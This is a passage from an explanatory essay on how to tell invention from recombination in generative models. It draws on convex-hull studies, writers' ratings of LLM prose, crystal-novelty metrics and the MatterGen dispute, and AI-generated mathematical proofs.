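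Balestriero and colleagues also tested embeddings from an image-classification network, because real images aren't spread evenly through a ball. They picked some of the 512 numbers in each embedding at random and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Dataset | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
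| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These test images came from the same sources as the training images, and nobody would call them inventions. If almost every new photograph is outside the hull, being outside it can't be a sign of originality. How far outside an image lies also matters. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10 test images is about 27% of the hull's diameter, and describes this as not too far.

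Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the choice of space in which to apply it. If all the data lies on a circle and the training set has points at 10 and 20 degrees, a new point at 15 degrees is between them in any ordinary sense. But the straight line between the training points cuts inside the circle, so the new point is outside the convex hull, even though it is inside when position is measured by angle.

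Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by showing that a hull test fails even for data on a one-dimensional curve if the curve bends through many dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot sees this as a reason to measure position along the curve, and used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep accuracy almost unchanged. In the compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull.

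Compression can create this result artificially, though. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. In the flattened versions, many corners appeared to lie among the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is easier to defend because it preserved the classifiers' accuracy, but it kept only the information used to name the object. Four or eight numbers may be enough to recognize a truck, but they are too few to describe a particular photograph of one, so the result is little evidence of whether a generated truck is a blend of training images.

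Bonnasse-Gahot also found that, even in the compressed space, closeness to training examples predicted correct classification of new images better than being inside the hull did. The effect was stronger in the more accurate networks.

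## Does distance from the training data show invention?

Distance from the training data is evidence of invention only if something else shows that the output is good. Ten words picked at random from a dictionary will almost certainly form a sequence that appears nowhere in a training corpus. Such a text scores near the maximum on n-gram novelty, the share of a text's word runs that are missing from the corpus, even though it is gibberish. Similarly, random static resembles no photograph, and a random jumble of atoms matches no known crystal.

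Psychologists commonly define creativity as novelty combined with appropriateness. What counts as appropriate depends on the field. A sentence in a story has to make sense in context, a crystal has to be stable, and a proof has to be correct. The two requirements often conflict, because most ways of departing from familiar examples make the result worse.

### What professional writers call creative

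Saakyan and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. In the main study, 50 passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*. OLMo (7 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (32 billion) each generated another 25 from summaries of those stories. The writers rated whether selected expressions made sense on their own, fitted the passage and seemed original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The main study and a small follow-up produced 8,618 ratings in total.

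The OLMo corpora are public, which made it possible to measure n-gram novelty by how hard each expression was to predict from the corpus. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty roughly doubled the odds that an expression counted as creative. But for expressions in the top quarter for novelty, about 91% of the ratings did not count as creative, and 79% of those expressions were not considered creative by any writer. This partly reflects a demanding standard, since writers called an expression original in only about 7% of all ratings. Even so, anyone who used the novelty score to pick out creative phrases would usually be wrong.

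The score also misses some good writing. About a quarter of the creative expressions were below average in n-gram novelty, and 8% were in the lowest quarter. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional disconnection. Its words and word order are ordinary, and its effect depends on the surrounding story, which a search for matching phrases ignores.

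In the human passages, n-gram novelty had no detectable relationship with how well an expression fitted its context, but in the models' passages, more novel expressions fitted worse. Each standard deviation increase in novelty lowered the odds of a good fit by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo 2. An unusual phrase from one of these models was therefore more likely to be a mistake than a *New Yorker* author's phrase with the same novelty score.

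The follow-up study tested five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that one of their expressions would count as creative were about half those for a human expression. Novelty again tended to go with a worse fit, but the sample was too small to tell this from chance. In one poorly fitting expression, GPT-5 described someone saying morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The results cover only two models from 2025, both since replaced, and compare them with published *New Yorker* authors, a higher standard than most people could meet.

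Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could make the same judgments as the writers. They scored its choices from 0 to 100, deducting for expressions it missed or wrongly flagged. GPT-5 scored about 41 at finding expressions that the writers considered original, compared with 10 for random choices. It was worse at judging appropriateness, which novelty scores do not measure. It scored only about 14 at finding expressions that did not fit, compared with 2 for random choices.

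In a separate set of passages, GPT-5's count of original expressions predicted which ones experts preferred. The Creativity Index, Lu and colleagues' measure of overlap with web text, also predicted their preferences, though slightly less well. Overlap in wording therefore helps predict what experts like, at least for competent imitations of famous authors.

### Counting new crystals

A model that generates crystals outputs a small block of atoms that repeats in every direction. Researchers usually rate such models by the share of their crystals that are:

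- **stable**, meaning that the calculated energy is below, or only slightly above, that of the best combination of known compounds with the same overall composition;
- **unique**, meaning that the crystal does not match another one from the same model;
- **novel**, meaning that it does not match anything in a reference collection.

(Materials scientists call the energy benchmark the convex hull, but this hull is a boundary of lowest energies and has nothing to do with averages of training examples.)

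Suppose a model generates 1,000 crystals and 400 are stable. If 50 of these repeat others and 200 of the remaining 350 match the reference collection, 150 are left, so the score is 15%. The score excludes almost all random arrangements of atoms because they are unstable, and it excludes copies of the training set because they are not new.

Stability and novelty can conflict here too. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025) describes an older model, CDVAE, that proposes compounds with up to nine elements. Its complex oxides are new more often than simpler compounds, but fewer of them are stable. A compound of many elements can break down into many other combinations, and it is stable only if it has a lower energy than all of them.

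The same crystal has many correct descriptions, because a researcher can rotate the repeating block, start it at a different atom or double its length. A program that checks whether two crystals match allows for these choices, then accepts any remaining difference within a tolerance. With a strict tolerance, a slightly stretched copy counts as new, while with a loose one, different crystals count as the same. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore checks for matches at three levels of tolerance.

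Comparing only the chemical formulas leads to mistakes, although it would be easier. *FamilySpace* (2026) reports a generated compound with the same proportions of elements as a known battery material, and notes that this does not make it the same crystal. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), a compound of yttrium, cobalt and silicon had a previously unreported structure, although its composition had been in the literature since 1974.

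A generated crystal that matches no training crystal may still be a small edit of one. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) examined crystals from Microsoft's model MatterGen that matched no training crystal, even allowing for swapped elements. One was a training crystal with a single nickel atom removed, and another was two training crystals stacked together. Oxygen appeared in 39.7% of the unmatched crystals but in only 25.9% of the training set. The paper attributes this to the large number of oxides in the training set, which let the model combine their usual building blocks in new ways. These crystals resemble the image mosaics made from training patches.

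### A compound from 1971

The most serious difficulty is disorder, in which two or more elements share the same set of positions in a crystal at random. The standard energy calculations need a definite atom at every position, so databases often represent a disordered compound by one or more ordered versions, which assign one element to each position. A repeating block with six metal positions, for example, can hold two tantalum and four chromium atoms in 15 ways. Some of these are equivalent by symmetry, but a matching program could still count several as separate compounds, even if the real material mixes the two metals at random.

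This question is at the center of a dispute about MatterGen. Microsoft's *MatterGen* announcement describes a training set of 608,000 stable materials from two databases, the Materials Project and Alexandria. As a demonstration, Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft used the model to generate a compound that would be hard to compress. They chose TaCr₂O₆, an oxide with one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, and reported that a laboratory had made a disordered version of it.

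Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was not new. In 1971, chemists described a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and others published its structure a year later. The two structures look different at first because their distorted groups of oxygen atoms point in different directions, but when one structure is rotated by a quarter turn, the atoms are in the same places to within the measurement error. The sides of the repeating blocks differ by 0.03% and 0.6%.

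The remaining difference is in the proportions of the metals. Tantalum was supposed to fill a third of the metal positions in Microsoft's compound, but it fills half of them in the old one. Juelsholt reanalyzed Microsoft's X-ray data and got 43%, which is slightly closer to the old compound than to the proposed one. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and can distort the estimated proportions. Juelsholt's fit is better, but he acknowledges that his figure could also be wrong because the published details of the X-ray instrument are incomplete.

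The paper's subtitle states that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", which is a stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports. The disordered compound from the 1970s was in the larger reference collection that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty. The training set contained at least three ordered versions of it, all with equal amounts of the two metals. Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed. His best argument is that tantalum and chromium oxides form a continuous series, so a model could propose endless "new" compounds by changing the proportions slightly.

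A new member of a known series could still be valuable if it had better properties. But the Microsoft sample had a lower bulk modulus (a measure of resistance to compression) than the older compound, at 169 gigapascals compared with 181. Juelsholt also faults MatterGen for not proposing the older compound. This criticism is less convincing, because the novelty check was meant to reject known compounds.

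Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so his paper does not include their response. They had already addressed part of his criticism in their original work, where they described the laboratory sample as disordered and acknowledged that some of MatterGen's iron oxides were probably ordered versions of disordered compounds. They also published the X-ray data that Juelsholt used. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) points out that their novelty check already tried to match ordered crystals with disordered ones. The check may have missed this case because the proportions of the metals were different.

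The dispute concerns one compound, so it does not show how often copying occurs. Apart from the iron oxides, Juelsholt could not find any other previously reported compound among MatterGen's public predictions. Similar mistakes have happened elsewhere. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes attempts to make 16 compounds chosen from databases of predicted crystals. The team made seven of its targets and different forms of two others. Three of these nine were nearly identical to known compounds in the training data. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* gives a higher count and says six of the seven targets had already been reported. It also warns that the main database of experimental crystals does not include everything in the literature.

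### A score that prefers a middle distance

The Transport Novelty Distance, from Hagemann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Novelty Distance*, replaces the yes-or-no match with a penalty that depends on distance. It gives a whole set of crystals one score, and lower is better. The researcher:

1. converts every crystal to an embedding, using a network trained to give rotated, shifted and repeated versions of a crystal nearly the same embedding;
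2. pairs the generated crystals with training crystals so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible;
3. gives each pair a penalty and averages the penalties.

For a pair at distance x, the penalty is

M × (τ − x) if x is less than τ

x − τ if x is τ or more

The cutoff τ is the distance at which a crystal stops counting as a near copy, and M sets how heavily the score penalizes copying. If τ is 2 and M is 3, the penalties are:

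| Distance to paired training crystal | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 (an exact copy) | 6 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 |

The ideal crystal is therefore exactly τ away from its partner. A near copy at distance 1 and a strange crystal at distance 5 get the same penalty, on the assumption that crystals far from the training data are usually unrealistic. The pairing also penalizes a model that keeps producing the same crystal, because only some of the repeats can have a close partner.

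Hagemann and colleagues chose τ to agree as closely as possible with the ratio test, which compares the distances to the nearest and second-nearest examples. They describe this rule as purely heuristic. To set M, they split the training set into two parts, paired examples from one part with examples from the other, and divided the number of pairs farther apart than τ by the number that were closer. If 5% of pairs were closer, M would be 19.

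In tests, the score rose almost linearly as training crystals replaced held-out ones. Large random shifts in the atoms' positions also raised it, though a small shift lowered it slightly. But replacing one element in a crystal with a chemically similar one almost eliminated the copying penalty. Chemists have long used such substitutions to find new compounds, so the score can rate a routine variation on a training crystal as almost entirely new.

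Hagemann and colleagues then scored 10,000 crystals from each of six models. ADiT came first, ahead of the held-out set of real crystals, and MatterGen was close behind both. CDVAE copied nothing but came last because its crystals were too unlike the training data. Hagemann and colleagues suspect that ADiT did well partly by producing loose copies, which the score hardly penalizes. The score also does not test stability directly. A good result means that the crystals are near known ones without being copies, but someone still has to check whether they could exist.

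This score would heavily penalize a stable crystal unlike anything in the training set, just as it would a jumble of atoms. That may be acceptable for comparing models, because jumbles are far more common than such crystals, but it makes the score unsuitable for recognizing an invention.

### Withholding the answer

Instead of measuring distance, a researcher can remove a known answer from the training data and see whether the model finds it. The *MatterGen* paper (2023) did this for some well-studied combinations of elements, removing all their known structures from the training set before asking the model for stable crystals. A generated crystal that matches a removed structure is both correct and new to the model, as long as no closely related structure remained in the data.

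*New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* includes a difficult test of this kind, using two compounds of nickel, tin and a rare-earth metal whose structures were known from experiments. Given the correct proportions of the elements, MatterGen generated 10,000 candidates for each compound. None matched the real structure, even at the loosest tolerance. The comparison used the model's raw output, without the usual step that moves atoms to lower the energy, so it may have understated MatterGen's ability.

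### Problems that nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a mathematical problem, no solution can be in the training data, however large or secret the corpus is. A correct proof must then be new, and no one has to choose an embedding or a cutoff to show that it is. Mathematics also has the clearest test of validity, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal version.

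This evidence depends on the problem being unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the announcement after Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, called it a misrepresentation. Bloom's site listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

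Finding the papers was useful, but GPT-5 had searched the literature rather than produced new proofs. As in the MatterGen dispute, people mistakenly relied on a check that missed earlier work. GPT-5 could search the web, so the solutions did not need to be in its training data. A novelty test for a model with search access therefore has to cover everything the model could look up as well as its training data.

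The proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless a huge class of difficult problems also has fast solutions. Specialists had worked on the conjecture for more than two decades, so it is hard to believe that they all overlooked a published proof. OpenAI also released a version for the proof checker Lean.

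The proof was new, but it proved an existing conjecture. The training data could have included thousands of pages about that conjecture, including arguments for believing it. Another result from 2026 was less predictable. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer.

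### A new result or a new method?

A proof can be new even if every part of it is old. A mathematician might solve an open problem by combining three published theorems that nobody had thought to use together. The result would be new, but the method would be closer to recombination than to invention. A model could do the same, so showing that the complete solution was not in its training data does not rule out recombination.

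In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. After years of trying to build such a construction, she knows the standard ones well and would probably recognize a variation on them, so her opinion is better evidence about the method than any distance score.

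Her judgment is still one expert's view of one proof. Like Bloom's list of open problems, it depends on what a person knows, and a similar idea could exist in a distant field under another name. Some other AI-generated proofs may use only familiar techniques.

Searching the corpus for matching words would not show whether the model invented the construction, because two proofs can share an idea without sharing a phrase or even a symbol. A more direct test would be to remove the most closely related papers from the corpus, train the model again and check whether it still produces the construction. Retraining a model of this size would be extremely expensive, and outsiders do not have the corpus. Even if the new model failed, the result would be ambiguous, because a human mathematician who had never read those papers would probably have failed too.
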